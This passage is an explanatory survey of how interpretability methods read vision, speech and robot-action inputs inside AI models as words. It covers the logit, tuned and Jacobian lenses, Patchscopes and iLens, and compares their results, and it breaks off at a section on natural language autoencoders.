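# What is lost when images, sounds and actions inside AI models are read as words

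## How images, sound and actions come to share a space with words

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output. One popular family of methods describes a model's internal state in words, by listing the entries in the model's vocabulary that lie closest to that state. Researchers developed these methods on models that handle only text, but now also use them on models that take in photographs and speech, and on models that steer robot arms. A short list of words may therefore have to describe a patch of grass in a photograph or the turn of a robot's wrist. How well it can do so depends partly on how images, sounds and actions get into and out of a language model.

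### A prompt on its way through the model

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "The dog chased the" and each word is one token. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, in a table. The four vectors then pass side by side through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the numbers. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers produces 128 hidden states for this prompt, and a researcher could try to put any one of them into words.

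A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the second "the" can take in something from "dog" and "chased". A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces what was there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at one position, leaving aside some rescaling, as

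new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output.

The model keeps a vector of running totals for each token, and every layer adds a positive or negative amount to each total. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Before the first layer, the vector for the last "the" holds little more than the identity of that word. After the last layer, it has become a forecast of the next word, with high scores for "cat" or "ball".

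### From patches to visual tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) adds pictures to this scheme and leaves most of it unchanged. The picture first goes through a vision encoder, a separate network that developers usually train beforehand. The encoder cuts the image into square patches; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example size. It flattens each patch into a row of pixel values, projects the row to a vector, and then combines information across patches using attention. As a result, the vector for a patch of fur also contains some information about the rest of the picture.

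The encoder's vectors differ in length and encoding from the language model's word vectors, so a connector has to translate them. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, define the connector as a function from the encoder's space to the language model's space. In practice it is a single linear layer, a small network of a few layers, or a module built on attention. Its outputs, called visual tokens, are placed in the same row as the word vectors of the question, and the same layers process both. They are tokens only in the sense that they hold places in that row. Unlike a word, which starts as one of the fixed entries in the language model's table of word vectors, a visual token can start anywhere in the space.

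The component that translates an image encoder's output for a language model can be surprisingly simple. Krojer's team paired three vision encoders with three language models, froze all of them, and trained only a three-layer connector for each pair on image captions. A GPT-4o-based judge gave the captions from these nine models an average score of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a released model. The three pairings with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, averaged 4.4, while the other six averaged 6.8. So a language model trained only on text can make some use of vectors from a network trained only on images, though this works much better when the encoder was trained with text.

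Released models are more complicated than this. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a study of how VLMs judge spatial relations, describes the Qwen3-VL family. A small network first merges neighbouring encoder features, so that one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels and a picture of 768 by 768 pixels becomes 576 visual tokens. The model also adds features from three intermediate layers of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the language model continues to receive visual information after its input layer.

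Models are trained differently on words and image patches, and this matters a great deal for word readouts. A model learns to predict the next token at text positions, but it usually isn't trained to predict anything at image positions. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that a VLM does not have to generate visual tokens, so developers leave them out of the error that training reduces. As a result, no training signal pushes the hidden state over a patch of fur towards a particular next word. That state only has to be useful to later positions, which draw on it through attention.

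### Sound and movement

Speech is harder to cut up than an image or a sentence. A waveform has "no obvious tokenization" (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*), and its words are mixed with everything else one can hear. An encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. Developers can keep these vectors continuous and send them through an adapter, which serves as a connector. Or they can sort the vectors into clusters and keep only each vector's cluster number, which gives discrete speech units.

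Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, compared discrete and continuous representations of speech built from the same encoders. For the discrete version, they used 2,000 clusters, collapsed runs of the same unit into one, and merged frequent sequences into longer units, which can be added to the language model's vocabulary alongside words. For the continuous version, they joined neighbouring vectors in pairs and applied one linear layer. They calculate that a second of speech takes about 819,000 bits as continuous vectors and 650 bits as cluster numbers, before any merging. They caution that much of the larger figure is numerical redundancy, but some of the difference is real. Using the language model Llama 3.1-8B and the encoder WavLM, they found that emotions were recognised correctly 65.9% of the time from continuous vectors and 36.1% from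 discrete units. Phoneme recognition was better with discrete units, with an error rate of 7.0% against 10.4%.

Some of what a listener would hear in a voice can thus disappear before the sound reaches the language model, and no later readout will find it. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) similarly argues that the form of the input controls how far accent, emotion and speaker identity can influence what the model does. Discrete units also have entries in the vocabulary, as words do, but nobody knows what to call them.

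A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction as input and outputs robot movements. In *OpenVLA* (2024), an openly released VLA, each movement consists of seven numbers. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and represented the bins as tokens, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary of the model's language model, Llama 2. The model then predicts a movement as it would predict seven tokens of text. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes how more recent designs bypass the vocabulary and pass features from the vision-language model to a separate output module that generates continuous movements.

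### Why any hidden state can be turned into words

Words leave the language model through one last step, a multiplication by the unembedding matrix. This fixed matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it with the last hidden state amounts to comparing that state with each token's vector in turn:

score of a token = (vector of that token) · (last hidden state).

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token.

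A model normally multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding matrix only after its final layer. Researchers call applying the matrix to earlier states the logit lens. Every hidden state in the language model has the same length, whether it is at the position of a word or an image patch, so the multiplication works anywhere and always ranks some word first. That makes the logit lens tempting to use, and there is also a decent reason to use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this reason to the additive form of the residual stream. The final state is the sum of what all the layers have contributed, so an earlier state is a partial sum, and its ranking may show the prediction as it forms.

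Vectors of the same length do not necessarily encode information in the same way, however. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that the logit lens assumes all layers use the same coordinates. In early layers, the lens tends to produce lists of words that make no sense. It would give a top-ranked word even for random noise of the right length. Its output is even less likely to be meaningful for image patches, because the model was never trained to predict anything from those states.

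People sometimes describe all this as reading a state in the "vocabulary basis". The term is loose. A basis of a 4,096-dimensional space has exactly 4,096 vectors, and there is only one way to write each point as a combination of them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which OpenVLA uses, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its word directions therefore form an overcomplete set, meaning that there are more of them than the space needs.

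A two-dimensional example shows that the same hidden state can be built from different words. Suppose three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the hidden state is (1, 1). That state equals the third word, the sum of the first two, or half of each of the three. All three answers are mathematically correct, so choosing between them requires an extra rule. *Verbalizable Representations* faces the same problem with its own word directions, and resolves it by allowing only combinations of a few words with no negative weights. This rule is sensible, but the researchers chose it, and another rule could give different words.

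If the word vectors span the whole space, then every hidden state exactly equals some weighted sum of them, even a state that encodes the precise green of a lawn. But that sum may have thousands of terms, too many for anyone to read. A word readout prints only the top five or ten, which can leave out much of what the state encodes.

### Readable, nameable, used

When a model processes a photograph of a dog standing on a lawn about three metres from the camera, one visual token might cover a patch of the dog's flank. Information in that token's hidden state is *readable* if some method can recover it, *nameable* if it has a word or short phrase that a reader would recognise, and *used* if altering it inside the model changes what the model does. Even in this one patch, information can have one of these properties without another, though people often treat them as the same.

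The patch is easy to name as part of a dog, and a readout that returns "dog" is at least some evidence that this fact is readable. The dog's distance is harder to name. "Three metres away" takes several tokens, and single words such as "near" and "far" are crude. No everyday word distinguishes 3.0 from 3.2 metres, though a robot reaching for the collar would need to tell them apart.

Yet researchers can recover distance accurately from hidden states. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to recover one kind of information. Dan trained probes to recover the depth of simple objects in rendered scenes from the visual tokens that cover them. The probe reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, on the vectors that enter the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, and 0.93 at layer 16. The same kind of probe reached 0.87 when Dan gave it exact pixel measurements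 instead of hidden states. The results therefore show that the information in the picture gets into the language model, but not that the model works out a better layout than the picture provides.

Whether information inside a model is readable also depends on the method used to read it and the layer examined. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports that a linear probe's error on depth in Qwen3-VL grew about twelvefold between the first layer and the last, and attributes this to depth becoming entangled with other information. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the easier question of which of two objects is closer. On rendered scenes, their probe stayed above 97% accuracy at every layer after the input. Both findings can be right, because the order of two objects may still be readable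 where the amount of depth is not.

Zou and Marttinen tested whether the model uses the distance information in its visual tokens. They rendered scenes in which the closer of two objects sits higher in the frame, the reverse of the usual pattern in photographs. A probe trained to read depth from the objects' visual tokens got the order right in 99.0% of these scenes, but the model's own answers were right in only 42.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Zou and Marttinen then strengthened the signal by shifting the two objects' tokens in opposite directions along the line the probe had found, always in favour of the object the probe had identified as closer. Accuracy rose to 71.4%, while shifts along random directions left it at about 41.5%. The tokens already contained the depth order, but it had too little influence on the model's answers.

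The influence such information can gain varies by model. The same procedure moved Gemma-4-12B only from 34.0% to 37.6%. When Dan swapped the depths of two objects inside the smaller Qwen3-VL models, at four times the natural strength, 7 to 9% of the answers flipped, compared with 2 to 3% for random edits. Even that effect is hard to attribute to depth, because an object's depth in those scenes is closely correlated with its height in the picture, and the edits could not separate the two.

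The word "dog" needs the same kind of test. A readout may correctly return it from the patch on the dog's flank while the model bases its answer on another patch or on the wording of the question. Krojer and colleagues' method finds fitting words for most visual tokens, but they state as a limitation that they have not studied whether those readings affect what the model does.

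## Matching a hidden state against a fixed list of words

A model that continues the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" with "eight legs" probably works out "spider" first, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Much of the interest in word readouts comes from the hope of detecting such intermediate words. Four methods try to do this by scoring every word in the vocabulary against a hidden state and listing the highest scorers. They differ mostly in what they do to the state before scoring, which can determine whether a reader sees "spider", "eight" or nonsense.

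### The embedding lens and the logit lens

The simplest method, the embedding lens, goes back to the table in which the model looks up each token at the start. It ranks words by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by both their lengths:

score of word w = (e_w · h) / (‖e_w‖ ‖h‖).

Here h is the hidden state and e_w is the word's vector in the input table. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The method assumes that the layers keep the input's coordinates. For text, this is trivially true before the first layer but can fail very soon after.

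In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist examined how quickly the input token fades from the hidden states of a 48-layer version of GPT-2. This model uses the same table to look up input words and score output words. After just one layer, the hidden states resembled the model's final output more than they resembled the input token. The input faded less abruptly when measured by rank. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 tokens, and in one passage the rare word "plasma" survived especially well. Still, a list of the ten nearest words would usually have missed the input token after the first layer.

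The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post, compares the state with the output end of the model:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h)).

W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard size, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing to the state.

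This didn't have to work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, but the unembedding matrix would then produce meaningless words from the earlier states. Two things discourage such rotations. Each layer adds to the old state, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the earliest readouts were sometimes nonsense, but later ones were often sensible guesses. After "model with 175", for example, the readout at an intermediate layer was "million".

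The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token rather than a prediction of the next one. They also found that the logit lens is systematically biased towards some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

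### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adds a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W norm(A h + b)).

The constant b adds what the later layers contribute on average, which the logit lens wrongly sets to zero. The matrix A converts one layer's coordinates into the last layer's. The researchers ran ordinary text through a frozen model and adjusted A and b until the lens's word probabilities matched the model's final ones as closely as possible. They quantified the mismatch with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

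The tuned lens's corrected predictions were better than the logit lens's at every depth the researchers tested in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. But the method assumes both that a linear map can do the translation and that the most useful description of a hidden state is the next-token prediction one can get from it. The second assumption is natural at the end of a sentence fragment but doubtful for image tokens, because models usually don't learn to predict anything from them.

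### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens also inserts a matrix for each layer, but gets that matrix from the model's response to small changes. Nudging a single number in a hidden state and running the remaining layers would show how far each number in the final state moves. Repeating this for every number in the hidden state would give a square table of sensitivities, called a Jacobian. In practice, researchers compute it by backpropagation, the same procedure that calculates the adjustments during training.

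A Jacobian describes one prompt and one pair of positions. The J-lens uses an average:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

J-lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h)).

The average covers all prompts, all positions t of the state, and all final positions t′ from t onwards. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 text passages of 128 tokens each, though ten were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses on their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

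If J were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the second formula would be the logit lens. The logit lens therefore assumes that a change in h passes through all the later layers unaltered. This is almost true near the output, where J approaches the identity and the two lenses give nearly the same words. They differ more in earlier layers, where the J-lens relies on a different assumption, that one average linear map can approximate many nonlinear layers.

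With this extra matrix, the method still compares a state with a fixed list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a single word's score before the softmax as the inner product of h with that word's direction, divided by a number that is the same for all words and so doesn't affect the ranking. Each layer has its own set of directions, one for every token in the vocabulary. A concept that takes two or more tokens to write has no direction of its own. "Prompt injection", for instance, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together.

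Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares the lenses on the prompt about webs, using Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is only one prompt, but results like it made the method popular.

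### What a model could say and what it is about to say

Averaging over prompts lets the J-lens find words that the model isn't about to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along some direction raises the final score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. It also raises "eight" by 4 in one prompt, which is about webs, but has no effect on "eight" in the other nine. A Jacobian from the web prompt alone would put "eight" first, but the average gives "spider" a score of 1 and "eight" only 0.4. The average favors "spider" because its link to the direction holds wherever the direction is active, whereas the link to "eight" depends on the task in the web prompt.

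Including later positions helps in a similar way. A model that has just read "webs" may not use the idea of a spider until several words later, so a measure based only on the next token could miss it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the difference between being able to say a word and being about to say it. They told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. They also added the J-lens direction for a word, such as "lightning", to the hidden states of the user's message. The model named the planted word in most trials. The added direction had a strong effect only at the point where the report was due, and did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in its reply. So the direction made the word available without forcing the model to output it.

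Averaging also throws things away. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive it. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

‖J v‖ = strength × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts.

Strength is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final states. The two consistencies lie between 0 and 1, and reach 1 when the individual effects all point the same way. A direction can therefore have a large effect in every prompt and still nearly vanish from J, if that effect changes from prompt to prompt or from one word to the next. J is likely to keep the topic of a document but lose grammatical information that changes with every word.

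Ostrow's team checked this on four openly released models and found that the main directions of J were consistently more coherent than random ones on held-out text. They also warn that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians that were averaged. A J-lens list therefore describes what a state would typically lead a model to say, which may be wrong for a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. Such lists can be a very good source of hypotheses about what a model is computing, but they aren't proof.

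### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens "too good at its job". On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color" in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the model onward. It also showed "Mars" in some layers, but lower in the list.

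The training target explains this. Suppose a state contains clues that the text is about Mars and the next word should be a colour. Across a large body of text, such clues tend to occur with the word "red", so training rewards the tuned lens for predicting "red" from them, whether or not the model has made that inference yet. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a tiny change to the state, which mostly passes through the later layers without setting off the further reasoning that a full-strength representation of Mars would.

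But Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to follow the model's developing guess at the next token from layer to layer, not to find Mars. A lens that gives "red" early does what they wanted, provided that the guess comes from the model and not from the lens. They had some evidence that it does. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they looked for the directions that most affected the lens's output and erased them from the model's hidden states. The directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

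The tuned lens does not always show the model's final answer. In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts with wrongly labelled examples. The predictions they read from an early layer were more accurate than the final output, which had fallen to the level of guessing. A lens that skipped to the final answer would have been just as wrong in the early layers. I therefore think the criticism that the lens skips ahead is a fair warning to people looking for intermediate steps, but too strong as a general description.

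Even judged by how well it predicts the output, the tuned lens has a problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its matrix A was effectively the identity, and that without the constant b, its readouts were almost the same as the logit lens's. All of its advantage in predicting the output at these depths therefore came from b, which is the same for every input. Adding b improves the average prediction but gives no information about how the model interprets a particular prompt.

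The J-lens was designed to find intermediate words, and the evidence favours it for that task. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the input nor the next output. The J-lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets, but there the researchers took their reading at a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token has little to do with the hidden word. When they instead scored the lenses on predicting the next token, the task the tuned lens was designed for, it was the best at every depth and the J-lens was the worst.

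Gurnee and colleagues also found that, on prompts that require several steps of reasoning, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word disturbed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. They describe the J-lens as causal and the tuned lens as correlational.

This distinction is less clean than it sounds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

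J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where y is the average of the present and future final states, treated as a function of h alone. The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary linear regression of y on h. In that case, a matrix built from small pushes and a matrix fitted to correlations would be the same. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan's team themselves find a gap between the two matrices in Qwen3-8B, and it widens towards the early layers.

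So the causal construction makes a difference in real models. Some of the J-lens's advantage may still come from its target, which includes all later positions, whereas the tuned lens is trained only on the next token. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity, so the average is less even than the formula suggests. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, known intermediate words appeared among the top ten in about 22 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from about 19.

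### J-space

Ranking words one at a time fills the list with near-duplicates, because directions for related words overlap. A state that contains "spider", for example, will also score highly on "spiders". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also look for a small set of J-lens directions that add up to approximately the state when given positive weights. They define the J-space as all the points that are exactly such a sum of at most k directions, with k usually no more than 25.

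The J-space is a union of cones. Despite its name, it is not a vector space, because the sum of two of its points can lie outside it. With k = 1, it consists of one ray for each word. A point on the "dog" ray and a point on the "lawn" ray both belong to it, but their sum generally does not. With k = 2, the sum also belongs, because the J-space now contains the whole wedge between the two rays. For larger k, the wedges become cones with more sides.

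The researchers arrived at the number 25 by adding word directions to the approximation until the next one helped less than a direction from a random set of the same size. In the middle layers, this typically happened after about 25. Several of those directions may together describe a single concept. The part of a hidden state that lies in J-space is the closest point to it that such a combination of directions can reach. The remainder is usually much larger, since J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in hidden states.

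### Three bands of layers

The word lists the J-lens produces depend heavily on the layer it reads. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth, and distinguish three bands. Up to about layer 38, the lists are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract content that often appears in neither the prompt nor the output. After that, they become predictions of the next token.

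One experiment shows the later change. The researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and took J-lens readings in the middle of the word "crookedly". The J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last few layers these words disappeared, and the top entry was "edly", the rest of the word that the model was copying.

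Several statistics change at about the same depths. At the start of the middle band, the scores begin to concentrate on a few words, and the same top word begins to persist across neighbouring positions. At the end of the band, that persistence drops, and agreement with the model's next token rises sharply. The researchers call the three bands sensory, workspace and motor, by analogy with the brain. They admit that they chose the upper boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of what separates the last two bands. The boundaries are also more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

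It isn't clear how far this pattern extends beyond large, recent models. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how it depends on a model's size, and *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on that much older model. *U-Space* (2026), which uses a similar average Jacobian to study uncertainty in language models, already relies on the pattern by taking its readings two-thirds of the way through every model.

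### Why are the early layers silent?

The noise in the first third of the layers has two possible explanations, and Gurnee and colleagues do not decide between them. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, because they are still processing spelling, grammar and similar features. Or the content may be there but the J-lens fails to read it, because these layers are the furthest from the output and a single linear map has to approximate most of the model.

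They do have one piece of evidence that something in the model changes at the boundary. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. Without using the J-lens, they measured how close the resulting state was to the state for each country alone. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's state or the other's and switched abruptly between them.

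This means the boundary is not just an artefact of the lens. But the earlier layers aren't necessarily empty. When the input was a single country rather than a blend, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. The model may resolve ambiguous cases at layer 38, while clear ones can be named much earlier.

Other work suggests that the lens is at fault. Yan and colleagues calculated the error in Qwen3-8B from two sources: replacing curved functions with straight ones, and the non-Gaussian shape of the data. Both errors were larger in layers further from the output. This would be expected if the J-lens were losing content in the early layers, but a large error doesn't show that there was any content to lose.

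A modified method, the R-lens, gives more direct evidence that the J-lens itself seems to cause at least part of the lack of readable words in early layers. The R-lens treats certain quantities, such as the rescaling factor in each normalisation step, as constants when calculating the Jacobian, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* reports that this greatly reduces the number of incoherent words in early layers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a published collection of such lenses, notes that the modification doesn't change the model's forward computation. Both lenses therefore read the same hidden states, and the difference in their output must come from the lenses. Coherent words could still be wrong, but the R-lens's developers also found that its directions for intermediate words have more causal influence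 than the J-lens's.

The answer may also differ between models. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes language models that received images through an added adapter. The researchers checked whether "dog" outscored "cat" more often on patches showing dogs than on patches showing cats. In one model, the J-lens distinguished the animals from the first layer on, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In three Qwen models, the same test showed no comparable early signal, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. Choosing between two given words is much easier than ranking the right word first in a whole vocabulary, so even the positive result doesn't mean "dog" would have appeared among the top-ranked words in an early layer.

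## Letting a model describe its own hidden states

The lenses described so far replace the model's remaining layers with at most one matrix, and they can only rank single tokens. The model already has those layers and can write whole sentences, so researchers have tried putting a hidden state back into a running model and letting the model describe it in words.

### Moving a state into another prompt

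Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed a general recipe for this. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model has made of the name "Alexander the Great" by some early layer. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt containing the name and copies the hidden state at the last word. The next step is to write a target prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", and to run a model on that. At a chosen layer, the researcher overwrites the state at the placeholder:

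state at X ← f(copied state).

If the same model processes both prompts, f can leave the state unchanged. Otherwise, f has to translate between the two models' spaces. The target model then runs as usual and generates text about whatever is now in X's position. For the final word of "Alexander the Great", states from the earliest layers produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only states from later layers produced text about Alexander. A list of the words nearest to the early states would hardly show this.

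The logit lens is a special case of this method in which the researcher inserts the state at the last layer, leaving only the unembedding matrix to apply. Inserting the state earlier often works better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt that repeats random tokens ("a → a; b → b" and so on) and ends with the placeholder, so that the model tends to repeat whatever the inserted state stands for. From layer 10 onward, their approach predicted the next token better than the logit lens and a regression-based version of the tuned lens in all four models they tested.

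### Where the answer comes from

The extra computation also makes the output harder to interpret. If a researcher inserts a state for "France" into "The capital of X is" and the model continues with "Paris", the state may have contained only the country, and the model could have retrieved the capital afterwards. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. The method does guarantee that the inserted state is the only information taken from the source prompt.

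The wording of the target prompt can also add information. If we insert the state of the visual token on the dog's flank at X in "The animal in this picture is X", attention lets X and everything after it draw on the word "animal". A state that encodes little more than brown fur might then be enough to produce "dog".

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such methods need the hidden state. They took questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and gave the model the original text and the question but no hidden state. Llama 3.1-8B answered 64% correctly on average. With Patchscopes it answered 38% correctly, even though an answer counted as correct if it appeared after inserting the hidden state at any layer. A version of the model fine-tuned to read hidden states also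 reached 64%. So a high score on these questions isn't evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the input text.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the hidden states. On most of the question sets, answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as using the fine-tuned reader. In tests where the describing model knew facts that the model under study did not, it often answered from its own knowledge. A fluent, correct description can therefore reflect the input or what the describing model already knows.

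### Cutting off the other positions

iLens removes one of these confounds. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, leave the state where it is and use no second prompt. They continue the computation through the remaining layers, but block attention to every other position. Attention normally takes a weighted average over several positions, with weights that sum to 1. Here only the state's own position is left, so it gets a weight of exactly 1. In each remaining layer, the state v changes as follows:

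v ← v + w · attention(v alone),

v ← v + w · feed-forward(v).

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns v into word scores as usual. The factor w is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01, which reduces the last layers' shift towards the next token. If w were 0 everywhere, v would never change and iLens would be the same as the logit lens.

For a given model and layer, the resulting word list depends only on the chosen state, not on a prompt or neighbouring image patches. But the feed-forward blocks still run, and they contain much of what the model has learned. A state that encodes only Mars could produce "red" if those blocks connect the two. iLens therefore shows what the model could get from this state alone, which may be more than the state contained. It also runs the model under conditions that never occurred in training, since a token in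 the middle of a prompt can normally attend to the tokens before it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested iLens on the visual tokens of 14 models that accept images. They used 50 samples for each of five tasks: identifying the shapes and colours of simple rendered objects, the objects in photographs, their attributes, and relations between them. The prompt asked for a general description and named no particular object. A method succeeded at a layer if the right word was among its top ten for at least one visual token covering the object. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over layers and tasks, for the five models the researchers report in most detail.

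| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | InternVL3.5-8B | Show-o2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 4.11 | 23.54 | 3.14 | 10.31 | 26.53 |
| Logit lens | 21.13 | 23.55 | 22.93 | 33.18 | 15.75 |
| J-lens | 13.28 | 38.76 | 38.48 | 38.67 | 47.56 |
| Patchscopes | 25.12 | 57.45 | 31.60 | 43.54 | 54.42 |
| iLens | 54.66 | 60.70 | 56.73 | 63.26 | 78.96 |

iLens comes first on every model, but the size of its lead varies a lot. On Qwen3-VL-8B it more than doubles the score of Patchscopes, while on Qwen3.5-9B it is only about three points ahead. It also finds words earlier. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the right word first reached the top ten at 31% of the model's depth on average, compared with 56% for Patchscopes. This adds to the evidence that some of the silence in early layers is the fault of linear lenses.

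The comparison doesn't show how much of iLens's gain comes from blocking attention. The researchers ran Patchscopes without tuning its default prompt for images. iLens also damps the last layers, and turning the damping off often lowered its scores. The comparison also leaves out LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues' method of comparing a hidden state with stored states of words in sentences.

The prompt confound may have affected their text experiments. On arithmetic problems, Patchscopes found the intermediate numbers and operations far more often than iLens did in most of the models reported in detail. Its scores on three Qwen models of very different sizes were 62.0%, 62.0% and 61.9%, while the other methods' scores varied widely between the same models. Such uniform scores would make sense if the target prompt encouraged the model to produce numbers regardless of the inserted state, though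 the researchers did not test this.

The criterion is also easy to meet. Qwen3-VL uses one visual token for every 32 by 32 pixels, so each test image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes roughly a hundred tokens. An object that fills a fifth of the picture covers about 20 of them, which gives the right word some 200 places to appear. This applies to all the methods, so their ranking may well hold, but a score of 55% doesn't mean that a typical patch has a 55% chance of a correct label.

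More importantly for images, every target is a word that the researchers knew in advance. They kept only spellings that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. The relation task uses the "non-spatial" relations from an existing dataset, and its target is the verb, such as "hold" for a man holding a pole. Even there, iLens scored only 19% on Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 77% for objects in photographs. No task covers whether the pole is to the left of the man, how far away he is, or the angle at which he holds it, so a method could score 100% without revealing any of these.

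### Natural language autoencoders

A method that writes sentences could in principle express things like distance and tilt, since "about three metres away, tilted slightly to the left" is ordinary English. But such a method is hard to train, because nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state to use as a training example.

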